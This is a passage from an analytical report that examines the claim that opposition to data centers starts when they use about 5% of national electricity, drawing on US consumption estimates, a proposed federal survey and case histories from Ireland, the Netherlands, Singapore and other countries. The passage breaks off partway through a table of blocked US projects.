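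The journalist Emily Atkin reported a higher figure from the same study, 31 million tons a year. It may come from a scenario in which the sites use more power. If so, and if the mix of power plants stayed the same, it would correspond to about 99 TWh, or 2.4% of US electricity. Atkin also called the study a massive undercount, which she blamed on a lack of disclosure rather than on the researchers. Her description is fair if applied to the whole industry, which the researchers did not try to count.

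### From 82 TWh to 256 TWh

IDCA's 6% comes to 256 TWh, about three times the Harvard-led team's figure. The two figures could both be right, because IDCA counted data centers of every size and did so a year later. That depends on how much electricity goes to the sites the Harvard-led team didn't count.

Growth accounts for part of the gap. Berkeley Lab's model implies that all US data centers used about 205 TWh in the study's twelve months and 260 TWh in the twelve months to May 2026, a rise of 27%. If IDCA's 256 TWh is correct for the later period, the same growth rate implies a total of about 202 TWh for the earlier one. The 403 sites used 82 TWh of that, so all other data centers would have used the remaining 120 TWh.

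| Part of IDCA's total | Energy (TWh) | Share of 4,260 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| The 403 sites, May 2024 to April 2025 | 82 | 1.9% |
| All other data centers, same period | 120 | 2.8% |
| Growth over the following thirteen months | 54 | 1.3% |
| IDCA's total, spring 2026 | 256 | 6.0% |

The 54 TWh of growth in the third row is plausible, though it may be a little high. The federal government expects US electricity use to rise 2% in both 2026 and 2027 (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*), and it rose by about as much in 2025. At that pace, US use grows by around 90 TWh in thirteen months. An increase of 54 TWh from data centers would be 60% of that growth, whereas the IEA put their share at half in 2025.

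The 120 TWh is harder to judge. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026), a summary of work by the Pew Research Center, put the number of operating data centers at more than 3,000 in February 2026. If around 2,600 of them were outside the study, they would have to average 46 gigawatt-hours a year each to use 120 TWh, a little under a quarter of the average for the 403. That is plausible, because the group includes every hyperscale site the researchers couldn't verify.

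Using 82 TWh in a year means drawing 9.4 GW on average, so the 403 sites would have between 13 and 19 GW of capacity, depending on whether they draw 70% or 50% of it. Goldman Sachs' figures imply that US data centers had about 36 GW of capacity at the end of 2024. The study would then cover between 37% and 52% of national data center capacity, which is consistent with the 41% of national data center electricity use implied by the table. However, "capacity" may not mean quite the same thing in both sources.

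The Harvard-led study does not independently confirm the 6% estimate, because the growth rate in the calculation comes from Berkeley Lab's model and the 120 TWh for the other sites is just the remainder. If the true share in spring 2026 were 5%, or 213 TWh, those sites would have needed only about 86 TWh, which is just as believable. The study is better evidence for a minimum. If its assumed rates of use are sound, the national share can't be much below 2%.

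*Climate Divide Data Centers*, by the German environmental research institute Öko-Institut, gives one other facility-based estimate of 247 TWh for US data centers in 2025, or 5.9% of the country's electricity. But the institute used BloombergNEF's database of about 6,700 data centers worldwide, and BloombergNEF's own estimate is also 5.9%, so the agreement between the two adds little evidence for the figure.

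### Permits for backup generators

Data centers normally keep diesel generators on site for blackouts. Because generators pollute, their owners need air permits, most of which are public. *US Data Center Power Use Set to Jump 50%*, a June 2026 Business Insider investigation, used these permits to estimate data centers' electricity use. Its reporters asked all 50 states and Washington, DC, for the permits issued through 2025, then estimated each site's use from the number and type of its generators.

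If every data center with a permit comes online, they will use 224 to 359 TWh a year, or 5.3% to 8.4% of forecast US electricity use in 2026. IDCA's 256 TWh falls in the lower part of that range. The range is wide because permits, like satellite images, don't show how busy the servers are. The estimate for a single campus near Eagle Mountain, Utah, is 1.9 to 3 TWh a year.

These totals estimate consumption once everything permitted is running. Regulators issued permits for 176 new data centers in 2025, the most in any year since the first permit in 1976, and Business Insider's total rose by 50%, or 97 TWh at the midpoint of the range. In Berkeley Lab's model, actual consumption rose by only 42 TWh in 2025, so the new permits equal more than two years of growth at that pace. QTS, the company building the Utah campus, objected that its current use was lower than the estimates, which is expected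 because the estimates include permitted capacity that is not yet running.

Business Insider nevertheless calls its figures "certainly an undercount". It has good reasons, provided the comparison is with eventual use and not with today's:

- Some developers build their own power plants and install no backup generators. xAI's complex in Memphis and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana therefore look far smaller in the permits than they are.
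- Google had permits fully or partly redacted as trade secrets for 17 of its 53 data centers, and Meta did for 4 of its 38.
- Equinix said it had 79 data centers built or under construction at the end of 2025. The reporters found permits for 56.

The estimate could also be too high. Meta said that it has 28 US data centers, not 38, and that some of the permits belong to offices. Removing the disputed facilities would hardly change the total, because Business Insider estimates that they account for 0.2% of Meta's data center electricity. Amazon called the method misleading because it produces a range, but this objection is weak because Amazon could supply the actual figure for its own sites.

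Permits are good evidence of where companies intend to build and roughly how large the sites will be, but they don't reliably indicate whether data centers use 5% or 6% of US electricity today.

### Electricity sales by state

Data centers' electricity use is spread unevenly across states. Fortune divided the Harvard-led team's estimates of that use by the total sales utilities reported in each state for 2024. By that calculation, the hyperscale sites in the study used the equivalent of 18.6% of the electricity sold in Oregon, 15.5% in Virginia and 13.1% in Iowa. Virginia has 142 of the 403 sites.

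Oregon's share has also grown quickly. The economics firm ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia estimated that data centers of all kinds went from about 3% of the state's electricity use in 2015 to about 23% in 2025. Data centers were associated with about 96% of the growth in the state's electricity sales between 2020 and 2025. If their share grew by the same percentage each year from 2015 to 2025, it passed 5% around 2018, about seven years before the country as a whole passes 5% in most models.

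Dominion Energy, the largest seller of electricity in Virginia, estimated that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. This is the closest figure to a metered share, because a utility knows which customers it bills and does not need to make assumptions about servers or rates of use. It covers only Dominion's customers, not the whole state.

These figures also give a rough idea of how much the Harvard-led study leaves out. In Oregon, the share for all data centers in 2025 is 1.2 times the study's figure for large sites in 2024, and in Virginia, Dominion's figure is 1.8 times the study's. Nationally, IDCA's total is 3.1 times the study's, so if IDCA is right, the study must have missed a much larger part of the load in other states than in these two. That could well be true, because a list of the biggest sites should be most complete where big sites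 dominate. However, the two states with the best figures do not directly support a national share of 6%.

Pew found that 89% of existing data centers are within five miles of another one. Because the load is so concentrated, opposition in states where data centers use a high share of the electricity is a fairer test of IDCA's 5% claim than the date when the national average passed 5%.

### Why the US has no metered total

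Utilities meter the electricity used by every large data center, but the readings are not added up into a US total. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, runs ten electric power surveys, but they collect data from the companies that produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity (EIA 2025). Utilities report their sales in broad categories: residential, commercial, industrial and transportation. A data center's use is therefore counted with that of shops or factories. Ireland, by contrast, has metered figures for data centers as a group.

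Operators seldom publish their own readings for individual sites. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley wrote to EIA in March 2026 to ask for mandatory reporting. In the letter, which Warren's office published, they argued that EIA could already require it under a 1974 law that covers facilities engaged in "major energy consumption".

Even if utilities reported sales to data centers separately, those records would miss some of the electricity data centers use. Business Insider found at least 20 permits for power plants meant to serve data centers, and electricity that a company generates for itself may not appear in utility sales records. As developers build more of these plants, a share calculated from sales will increasingly understate data centers' true share.

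### The proposed federal survey

EIA began with three voluntary pilot studies, launched on 25 March 2026, using online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centers in those places and planned to ask each about at least one site. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, the site, its servers and its cooling. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), EIA told senators in April that it planned a mandatory survey.

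The formal proposal followed on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) summarizes the official notice. EIA would send the new Form EIA-872, the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, each year to data centers whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 megawatt. It expects about 1,400 respondents and estimates that each would spend just under nine hours and about $830 on the survey, for a total of 12,200 hours. It will accept public comments until 26 January 2027 and intends to run the first survey later that year, covering 2026.

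According to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026), the proposed definition of a data center includes separate buildings and clearly marked-off areas within buildings, together with their cooling and backup power. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling systems also counts as a data center, which may be one reason EIA expects 1,400 responses when Pew counted more than 3,000 data centers.

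The survey could settle the dispute over the current national share. For 2026, Berkeley Lab's model implies 302 TWh, or about 7%, while BloombergNEF, Gartner and IDCA all estimate about 250 TWh, or about 6%. A reasonably complete survey would easily show which is closer. If the final form asks for both capacity and consumption, the survey would also show whether data centers draw closer to 50% or 70% of their capacity.

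The survey would leave out sites below 1 megawatt, so it couldn't fully test IDCA's explanation that small server rooms account for its high figure. But even a room just under that threshold, running at full load all year with average cooling, would use only about 12.7 gigawatt-hours. It would take about 5,000 such rooms to use 64 TWh, the difference between a 4.5% share and a 6% share, and most server rooms in ordinary offices are far smaller. The treatment of cryptocurrency mines could make more difference, and the definition as reported doesn't mention them.

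The survey's usefulness also depends largely on whether companies have to answer. The notice does not specify this, despite what EIA told the senators in April. If the survey is voluntary and one of the largest cloud companies declines, EIA will have to estimate a large part of the total, much as researchers do now.

EIA would publish the results only as aggregates, under a law that protects the confidentiality of survey responses. Finding out how much electricity a particular site uses would require something more like the Data Center Oversight Act, a bill from Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) says the bill would require operators to disclose each facility's owner and its energy and water use, with fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to report.

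According to 商傳媒, Congress passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 1 December. The bill requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, the survey in which utilities report their sales. The survey could then provide metered data on data centers' shares of state electricity sales, to compare with the estimates for Oregon, Virginia and Iowa and to show which other states are above 5%.

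Neither change would provide data for earlier years. The first EIA-872 survey would cover 2026, by which time most estimates already put data centers above 5% of US electricity use. Researchers will still have to use models to find out when the share crossed 5% and whether opposition came before or after.

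## Country histories as a test of the 5% claim

The statistics offices of Ireland and the Netherlands publish data centers' yearly share of national electricity, going back to 2015 and 2017 respectively, so readers can look up the share in the year a dispute began. The United States has no such yearly record.

If the 5% claim is right, there should be little organized opposition in countries where data centers use less than about 5% of the electricity, and a lot in countries where they use more. Opposition should also grow at around the time a country's rising share passes 5%, or the number has no special meaning.

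### What a fair test needs

Testing the 5% claim requires each country's share from the year when opposition started. Data centers used 4.6% of Dutch electricity in 2024 but 2.4% in 2019, when Amsterdam stopped construction of new ones. Shares nearly always rise, so using today's share for an old dispute makes the threshold look higher than it was.

Testing the claim also requires countries without public opposition to data centers, which IDCA's list of troubled countries leaves out. Only those countries can show whether a low share goes with a lack of opposition.

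The result depends heavily on the definition of "opposition". Neighbors appeal against all kinds of large buildings, so a dispute over one site is weaker evidence of national opposition than a national halt to construction, and it makes sense to score the two separately. IDCA also claims that governments move from incentives to regulation at the same 5% level.

Even with good data, this test has two problems. People object to planned data centers, but the share includes only electricity used by those already running. Successful opposition also keeps the share down. A country that stops construction at 3% may never reach 5%, and years later it will look like a country with few data centers and little opposition.

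### Ireland

Ireland has the best figures of any country in the test. They come from its Central Statistics Office (CSO), and the percentages below have one more decimal place than the office publishes.

| Year | Data centers (TWh) | Share of metered electricity | Growth in data centers' use | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.24 | 5.0% | – | Appeals against Apple's Athenry site |
| 2016 | 1.48 | 5.8% | 20% | March in favor of the Athenry site |
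| 2017 | 1.76 | 6.8% | 19% | |
| 2018 | 2.18 | 8.2% | 24% | Apple abandons Athenry |
| 2019 | 2.49 | 9.4% | 14% | |
| 2020 | 3.03 | 11.2% | 22% | |
| 2021 | 4.01 | 14.1% | 32% | National campaign, limits on grid connections |
| 2022 | 5.27 | 17.7% | 31% | |
| 2023 | 6.34 | 20.7% | 20% | |
| 2024 | 6.97 | 21.9% | 10% | |
| 2025 | 7.66 | 23.2% | 10% | New connection policy |

According to the background notes to the CSO's *Metered Electricity Consumption by Data Centres increased by 10% in 2025*, these meter readings cover every connection to the mains network but don't identify which ones are data centers. Statisticians find the data centers by searching for operators' names, reading industry reports and checking what the largest customers do. They will miss a server room inside an office block, and a mains meter doesn't record the electricity a site generates for itself. The true share is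 therefore more likely to be a little above 23% than below it.

Some publications give 9.4 TWh as Irish data centers' electricity use in 2025. *How we all pay for Big Tech* (Fearon, Bresnihan and Brodie, 2026), a working paper that calls for a moratorium, pairs that figure with the 23% share. But 9.4 TWh is a forecast by EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, and the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU) presented it as a forecast in its December 2025 announcement. It would be 28% of the 33.0 TWh that Irish meters recorded in 2025, whereas the 23% share corresponds to 7.66 TWh.

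The earliest well-documented dispute began when the share was 5%. Apple announced a large data center at Athenry, County Galway, in February 2015, and the county council approved it that September. Appeals went to the national planning board two days later, according to a chronology in The Irish Times. Eight parties appealed, including a group called Concerned Residents of Lisheenkyle. The board held a four-day hearing and approved the project in August 2016. Two objectors then went to the High Court, which rejected their case in October 2017.

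Apple gave up on the Athenry data center in 2018, while the objectors were seeking a further appeal. The opponents' victory is weaker support for the 5% claim than it looks, because many residents wanted the data center. The Irish Times' *Apple scraps plan for €850 million data centre in Athenry* reported that more than 2,000 people had marched through the town in November 2016 in support of the project. A handful of determined objectors and a slow appeals process stopped it.

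National politics changed much later. The Irish Times' *Power-hungry data centres fuel increasingly fractious debate about squeezed national grid* (2026) dates the row to 2021, when a senior EirGrid executive remarked on the industry's enormous demand for power. That year People Before Profit, a small left-wing party, introduced a bill that would have banned new data centers, along with liquefied gas plants and other new fossil fuel infrastructure (Data Center Dynamics, 2021). The Social Democrats put down a motion for a temporary pause. Friends of the Earth backed the motion in *Ireland sleepwalking into a disaster with data centre growth*, called for a moratorium on new grid connections, and mentioned thousands of emails to members of parliament and a planned demonstration outside the Dáil, the lower house. Within two weeks a councillor had put a motion to South Dublin County Council (2021)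 asking ministers to legislate for a moratorium.

The campaigners' main argument was about the climate. In the debate on the bill in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2021), a supporter asked how anyone could reconcile more data centers with the country's targets under the Paris agreement. The campaigners were also looking ahead to data centers that were not yet running and so did not count toward the 2021 share of electricity. *Speech on Data Centre Moratorium* (Bacik, 2021) reproduces the Social Democrats' motion, which counted about 70 existing data centers, eight more under construction, and another 25 to 30 in planning.

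In June 2021 the regulator, CRU, proposed that grid companies rank applications by whether the site was in a constrained part of the network, mainly Dublin, and by whether the data center could supply its own power or cut its demand on request. It said a moratorium was not appropriate. In November it tightened the rules to allow connection offers to data centers only when they were consistent with the needs of the system. The law firm William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections* describes the result as a de facto moratorium, contrary to government policy.

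CRU replaced those rules in December 2025. New data centers can connect to the grid again, including in constrained areas if the grid companies find room, but they must provide enough generation or storage to match the most power they could draw. Within six years, they must also meet at least 80% of their annual demand from additional Irish renewable projects. Data centers below 1 megavolt-ampere, roughly a megawatt, are exempt.

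So Ireland blocked new data centers when they used 14% of its electricity and partly lifted the block at 23%, the opposite of what we would expect if opposition began at a threshold. The government has supported the industry throughout. When the Labour Party called for a moratorium and a levy in 2026, The Journal's *Energy minister says data centres are good for Ireland* reported that the minister, Darragh O'Brien, rejected the motion and compared data centers to Germany's car industry.

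Fearon and colleagues object to that comparison, and their figures also bear on the 5% claim. German carmakers used 12.86 TWh in 2024, about 3% of German demand, and employ around 400,000 people, while Irish data centers use 23% of Ireland's electricity and directly employ about 3,300. If voters weigh an industry's electricity use against what they get in return, they could react very differently to two industries with the same share.

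Ireland fits the claim closely for local disputes, because the Athenry appeals came in a year when the share was 5.0%. But the CSO's series starts in that year, so it can't show whether there was less opposition at 4%. Ireland fits poorly for national opposition, because the share was above 5% from 2016 to 2020, and reached 11%, before the national campaign began. Growth did speed up in 2021, when data centers' electricity use rose by 32%, the fastest growth in the series.

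### The Netherlands

The Dutch record contradicts the claim more directly, because authorities there halted construction when the share was half of 5%.

In July 2019 Amsterdam and its neighbor Haarlemmermeer, the municipality around Schiphol airport, stopped approving new data centers. The responsible aldermen said that the buildings took up a lot of space and put a heavy load on the electricity grid, and that municipalities had little control over where they were built (Computer Weekly, *Dutch authorities temporarily halt datacentre construction*). According to Proper's *Too Much Information* (2019), the city had attracted technology companies with favorable taxes and fairly cheap electricity, and now found the strain on its property market and power networks untenable. Haarlemmermeer's official notice, *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019), put the situation "on hold" for one year,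 and Data Center Dynamics reports that the halt ended after a year.

Data centers used 2.42% of the Netherlands' electricity in 2019, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands’ electricity*. Its earlier release, *Electricity supplied to data centres, 2017-2019*, gives 2.7% because it measures their share of electricity supplied through the national grid rather than of all electricity consumed. Both figures leave out the server rooms of universities, hospitals and other organizations whose main business is something else. Those rooms would have had to use more electricity than the dedicated data centers to raise the 2.42% share to 5%.

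Officials imposed the halt, and the trade association complained that it was sudden and made without consultation. The halt shows that governments may restrict data centers when their share of electricity use is well below 5%, but it isn't evidence of a mass protest.

Amsterdam acted early because so much of the industry was there. Data centers in Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer used 1,230 of the 2,740 gigawatt-hours that Dutch data centers consumed in 2019, according to a parliamentary document in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publication service. That is 45%, in two municipalities with about 6% of the population. If everyone else there used electricity at the national average rate, data centers accounted for around 16% of the two municipalities' total. This estimate is rough because Amsterdam has less heavy industry than the country as a whole, but it explains why data centers'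 2.4% national share could feel like a lot. Liander, the local grid company, expected data centers to use as much as 37% of the city's energy by 2030, according to Global Construction Review.

The national halt followed in February 2022. According to CMS's *Netherlands prohibits creating hyperscale data centres until national guidelines are passed*, the interior ministry barred municipalities from rezoning land for any data center of at least ten hectares and 70 megawatts. It exempted only Hollands Kroon and Het Hogeland, two northern municipalities with space, existing hyperscale sites and wind power nearby. A draft decree in June would have made the ban permanent, and in November the ministry extended the temporary ban. Data centers used 3.3% of Dutch electricity in 2021 and 4.0% in 2022.

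Public opposition played a much larger part this time. Meta planned a data center on farmland near Zeewolde, a town in the province of Flevoland, that would have used as much power as a city of 460,000 people. The town council changed its zoning plan to allow the project at the end of December 2021. In the local elections the following March, Leefbaar Zeewolde, a party that campaigned against the data center, won an absolute majority. According to DutchNews.nl's *Facebook puts Zeewolde data centre plan on hold after protests* (2022), a majority of the national parliament then urged ministers to stop construction, and Meta put the project on hold an hour later. The Senate had already voted in December to suspend the sale of state-owned land for the site. Flevoland had also introduced its own temporary moratorium in 2021, but the Meta project avoided it, according to Data Center Dynamics.

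Dutch opposition was significant by any reasonable definition. Voters voted out a council over a data center, and the country's parliament sided with them. This happened when data centers used 3% to 4% of the country's electricity, and their share was still below 5% in 2024, the latest year with official figures.

Dutch restrictions on data centers may be part of the reason their share of the country's electricity has not reached 5%. Growth in their electricity use slowed from 58% between 2018 and 2021 to 37% over the next three years. In a recent answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government doubted a forecast that data centers would use 15% of Dutch electricity within five years. It said that grid congestion, limits on nitrogen pollution and stricter siting policy left little room for substantial expansion.

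### Singapore

Singapore's government stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and began admitting a limited number of efficient ones in 2022. By its own figures, data centers used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020. Officials stopped approvals because land, electricity and room for carbon emissions are scarce on a small island.

This case supports half of the claim. The government moved from welcoming data centers to restricting them when their share of electricity was somewhat above 5%, but residents did not campaign against them as residents did in Ireland and Zeewolde. The case therefore provides no evidence about when public opposition begins.

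Singapore is also a city-state, so its national share is effectively a local one. It acted at a lower share than Amsterdam, where data centers probably used well over 10% of local electricity when the city acted.

### Germany, the UK and Denmark

IDCA lists Germany among the countries with the most political unease and estimates that data centers use 9.5% of its electricity. The Borderstep Institute, a Berlin research group that has long tracked the industry, estimates that German data centers used about 20 TWh in 2024, or 3.9% of the 507 TWh that IDCA's numbers imply for the whole country. A 9.5% share would be about 48 TWh, 28 TWh more than Borderstep's estimate. IDCA attributes its high figure to servers that family firms keep on their premises, but Borderstep's estimate also includes smaller installations.

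Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 required new data centers to meet efficiency standards and reuse part of their waste heat, but the country hasn't halted construction nationally. If regulation counts as the shift IDCA has in mind, Germany made it at about 4%. If only a halt counts, Germany is below 5% and hasn't yet made the shift.

The UK is similar. The British government estimates that data centers used 2.5% of the country's electricity in 2025, about half the supposed threshold, and local disputes had begun by then. Residents and Three Rivers District Council in Hertfordshire opposed a large data center on protected countryside at Abbots Langley, and the council refused permission in January 2024. The national government, meanwhile, was moving toward more support for data centers. Ministers designated them as critical national infrastructure later that year and overturned the Abbots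 Langley refusal in 2025.

Denmark is a useful comparison with Ireland because Apple announced its Danish and Galway projects in the same month. Work on the Danish site started in October 2016, the same month the Irish objectors went to court, and Apple announced a second Danish data center the following July. Large technology companies had barely begun to build in Denmark then, so data centers probably used a much smaller share of electricity there than in Ireland. The quieter Danish reception would therefore fit the 5% claim, but it would fit equally well with a difference in planning law, since the Irish system let a few individuals take a case from the county to the planning board and then to the courts.

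It is harder to tell whether Denmark is now above 5%. IDCA's league table, as Computer Weekly reproduced it, puts data centers' share of the country's electricity at 8.4%, but if IDCA overstates Denmark's share as much as it overstates the Netherlands', the real share is about 4%.

### Japan and Chile

If the claim is right, countries where data centers use less than 5% of electricity should have no public opposition to them. But in Japan, residents of Hino City, in western Tokyo, petitioned against a planned data center in 2026. IDCA puts Japan's share at 1.5% in one list and 1.2% in the other. These figures may be wrong, but not by enough to bring Japan to 5%. IDCA's figure for Ireland is too low by a factor of 2.8, the largest such error among the countries with official figures, and the same error for Japan would put its share at only about 4%.

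Chile's best-known dispute started in 2019, when residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, organized against a planned Google data center. Their main concern was water, because the cooling system would have drawn on groundwater during a long drought. An environmental court partly revoked the permit in 2024, and Google said it would redesign the project. Chile uses roughly 80 TWh of electricity a year, so a 5% share would require data centers to draw more than 450 megawatts on average. The few large sites operating in 2019 could not have used nearly that much.

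If the Irish case counts as opposition starting at 5%, then the Chilean and Japanese cases count as opposition starting far below 5%. IDCA could fairly reply that a petition in one city and a fight over one site are not "significant" national opposition, but Athenry was also a fight over one site.

The opposition in Cerrillos is also a problem for any threshold based on electricity share. People there objected to a data center because of its water use, and data centers' share of national electricity has no obvious connection to how much groundwater a suburb has left.

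### High shares without much trouble

A country well above 5% with little public opposition would count equally against the claim. Lithuania appears to be one, with a share of 11.1% in IDCA's league table. BeBeez (2025) republished an interview with the head of Ignitis, the country's largest energy supplier, that presents Lithuania as an increasingly attractive place to build, with accelerated approvals and a strong grid. This does not look like a government turning from incentives to regulation.

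Neither part of this evidence is strong. An energy supplier that hopes to sell power to data centers is unlikely to say much about local complaints, and IDCA's 11.1% share is suspiciously high. Lithuania uses something like 12 TWh a year, so its data centers would have to draw about 150 megawatts on average, which is a lot for a country that the interview presents as an emerging market.

Ireland between 2016 and 2020 is a better example, because its figures for data centers' share of electricity use come from meter readings. That share was above 5% for all five years, during which Ireland had scattered planning disputes, a march in support of a data center, and a government eager for more data centers.

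### Counting the cases

| Country | Event | Scale | Share at the time | Source of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Athenry appeals, September 2015 | Local | 5.0% | CSO, metered |
| Ireland | Campaign and connection limits, 2021 | National | 14.1% | CSO, metered |
| Netherlands | Amsterdam area halt, July 2019 | Local | 2.4% | Statistics Netherlands |
| Netherlands | Hyperscale freeze, February 2022 | National | 3.3–4.0% | Statistics Netherlands |
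| Singapore | Pause on new sites, 2019 | National | About 7% (2020) | Singapore government |
| UK | Abbots Langley refusal, January 2024 | Local | About 2.5% (2025) | British government |
| Japan | Hino City petition, 2026 | Local | 1.2–1.5% | IDCA |
| Chile | Cerrillos campaign, 2019 | Local | Well below 5% | Rough calculation |
| Germany | No national halt | – | About 4% (2024) | Borderstep |
| Denmark | No national halt dated | – | Uncertain | – |
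| Lithuania | Little visible opposition | – | 11.1%, doubtful | IDCA |

Five countries in the table have a dated local dispute or halt. Ireland's came at 5.0%, and those in the Netherlands, the UK, Japan and Chile came at lower shares. On this evidence, a large project that people nearby don't want can lead to serious local opposition at almost any share of a country's electricity.

National halts fit the claim much better. Singapore stopped new projects at a share above 5%, and Ireland effectively did too, while the UK, Germany, Japan and Chile have been below 5% and haven't had a national halt. Only the Netherlands doesn't fit, so the claim matches six of seven countries, leaving out Denmark and Lithuania, whose shares are too uncertain.

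A 5% threshold classifies six of the seven countries correctly, but so do thresholds of 3% and 6%. The 3% threshold gets the Netherlands right but Germany wrong, the reverse of the 5% threshold. The seven histories therefore don't favor 5% over nearby thresholds, and with so few cases, one revised estimate could change how the thresholds rank.

Four of the six successes are also easy ones. Most countries have low shares and no national halt, so a rule that predicts calm at low shares will be right most of the time wherever the threshold is set. The few countries that imposed a halt are more informative, and they did so at shares of about 3.5%, 7% and 14%. The rule does worse if Ireland is scored year by year, because it fails in each of the five years from 2016 to 2020. Raising the threshold to 12% would fix those years but make the rule wrong about Singapore, which imposed its halt below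 that share.

### How errors in the shares move the threshold

IDCA drew its threshold from its own national shares, and these differ widely from the figures that governments and national researchers publish.

| Country | IDCA's overview | IDCA's league table | National figure | Year of national figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Approaching 9% | 8.2% | 23.2% | 2025 |
| Singapore | Above 9% | 19.5% | About 7% | 2020 |
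| Netherlands | Above 9% | 9.7% | 4.6% | 2024 |
| Germany | 9.5% | 6.1% | About 4% | 2024 |
| UK | 5.8% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2025 |

The Irish error is the most surprising, since the correct figure is on a government website. IDCA's 8.2% equals the metered share for 2018, so IDCA may have used old data. In 2025, 8.2% of Irish electricity would be 2.7 TWh, barely a third of data centers' metered use.

The other errors go in the opposite direction. Growth since 2024 explains only part of the Dutch error. If Dutch data centers' electricity use kept growing at its recent pace of about 11% a year and total consumption stayed flat, their share in spring 2026 would be about 5.6%, well below 9.7%.

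IDCA may also have confused installed capacity with average use, which would explain more of the discrepancy. Data centers often draw only about half of their capacity, so treating capacity as consumption roughly doubles the estimate. IDCA's Dutch figure is 2.1 times the official one, and its 5.8% for the UK is 2.3 times the government's. A 19.5% share of Singapore's annual electricity use, roughly 55 TWh, would mean an average draw of about 1.2 GW. The government put the country's total data center capacity at a little over 1.4 GW in 2024. If data centers drew a typical 50% to 70% of that capacity, they would use about 11% to 16% of Singapore's electricity. So the share has probably risen well above its 2020 level, though not to 19.5%.

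These mistakes change the order of the countries, and any correlation between shares and political trouble depends on that order. IDCA puts the Netherlands above Ireland, but by official figures Ireland's share is about five times the Netherlands'.

The differences between sources also change the apparent threshold. Among the countries that IDCA's overview describes as uneasy and gives a precise share for, the UK has the lowest share, at 5.8%. A reader who saw only those numbers might well conclude that trouble begins at about 5%. The same reasoning gives 3.6% with the league table's figure for the UK, and 2.5% with the British government's. IDCA hasn't said that it found its threshold this way, but a rule that depends on one-point differences isn't reliable when the data are off by a factor of two or three.

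Using the wrong figure for data centers' share of electricity can reverse the conclusion drawn from Germany. The country has had no national halt, which contradicts the claim that halts come above 5% if its share is 9.5%, but fits the claim if its share is 4%. If the evidence is local unease instead, these results are reversed.

### The best case for a rough regularity

IDCA's claim is still better than a random guess. In all three countries in this group that imposed a national halt, or something close to one, data centers had already come to use a noticeable share of the electricity. No country in the group halted construction nationally when data centers used only 1% or 2% of its electricity. The many countries where data centers use almost no electricity have little construction to halt.

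It is also reasonable to expect such a pattern, because data center growth affects the grid more as data centers' share of demand rises. At 0.5% of national demand, even very fast growth hardly affects a grid company's plans. At 5%, 30% growth in a year adds 1.5% to national demand, which may be more than all other customers add combined. In Ireland, data centers accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in metered electricity use between 2015 and 2025. When data centers add this much demand, grid companies have to refuse some customers or build faster, and ministers become involved.

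This mechanism depends as much on how fast data centers' consumption is growing as on their share of electricity. Irish data centers' consumption was rising by 32% a year when the regulator stepped in, and Dutch consumption had risen by 66% in the two years before the Amsterdam halt. The Dutch national freeze fits less well, since growth had slowed to about 17% in 2021, but by then Meta's proposal for one enormous project had made data centers a national issue. Data centers caused less political trouble in Ireland in 2019, when they used 9% of the country's electricity, than Meta's proposal did in the Netherlands, where their share was less than half that.

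These histories could support a much looser claim than IDCA's, that national restrictions become more likely once data centers use a few percent of a country's electricity and are growing quickly. Restrictions have come at national shares from about 3% to 14%. Local opposition starts earlier and depends on where the data centers are built. The general warning to developers that IDCA's research chief gave Storrow is reasonable, but anyone who assumed a project was safe below 5% would have been wrong in Zeewolde, Cerrillos and Abbots Langley.

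## Blocked projects, moratoria and laws in the United States

Towns and counties decide where most American data centers can go, while states set many of the rules on taxes and grid connections. The 5% claim can therefore be tested in two ways within one country. The first test is whether organized opposition appeared before data centers used 5% of the nation's electricity. The second is whether opposition is greater in states where data centers use a larger share of electricity, since that share varies much more between states than it has changed nationally.

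### How Data Center Watch counts projects

The most widely quoted figures for blocked projects come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI company 10a Labs. Its researchers search local news, government filings, petitions and social media for disputes over large data centers. Their first count, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covers 28 states and about two years up to March 2025. Blocked projects make up $18 billion of the total and delayed ones $46 billion.

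A project counts as blocked if local authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws because of opposition. It counts as delayed if a dispute has disrupted its schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. The delayed category is broad enough to include a $3 billion project in Powhatan County, Virginia, that officials approved in October 2024. It was still listed as delayed the following March because it needed a new substation and opponents were looking for other ways to stop it. A $12 billion project in Culpeper County is also listed as delayed, even though the planning commission unanimously rejected it, because the county's elected board hadn't made a final decision.

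Developers sometimes revive blocked projects. Tract withdrew a $14 billion proposal in Arizona in May 2024, then announced a similar one nearby in August with the local mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the two as separate projects, so it still counts the first as blocked. That proposal accounts for more than three-quarters of the blocked total, which would be about $4 billion without it.

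Four projects in Virginia account for nearly all of the delayed total, at $45.7 billion. The largest is the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County. Together with Tract's withdrawn proposal in Arizona, the four projects make up 93% of the $64 billion in the first national count.

### Why the dollar totals mislead

Later counts are much higher but fluctuate widely. The second-quarter figure for 2025 is from Data Center Watch, and the full-year figure from The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). The 2026 figures are from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*.

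| Period | Projects | Value blocked or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | – | $64 billion |
| April to June 2025 | – | $98 billion |
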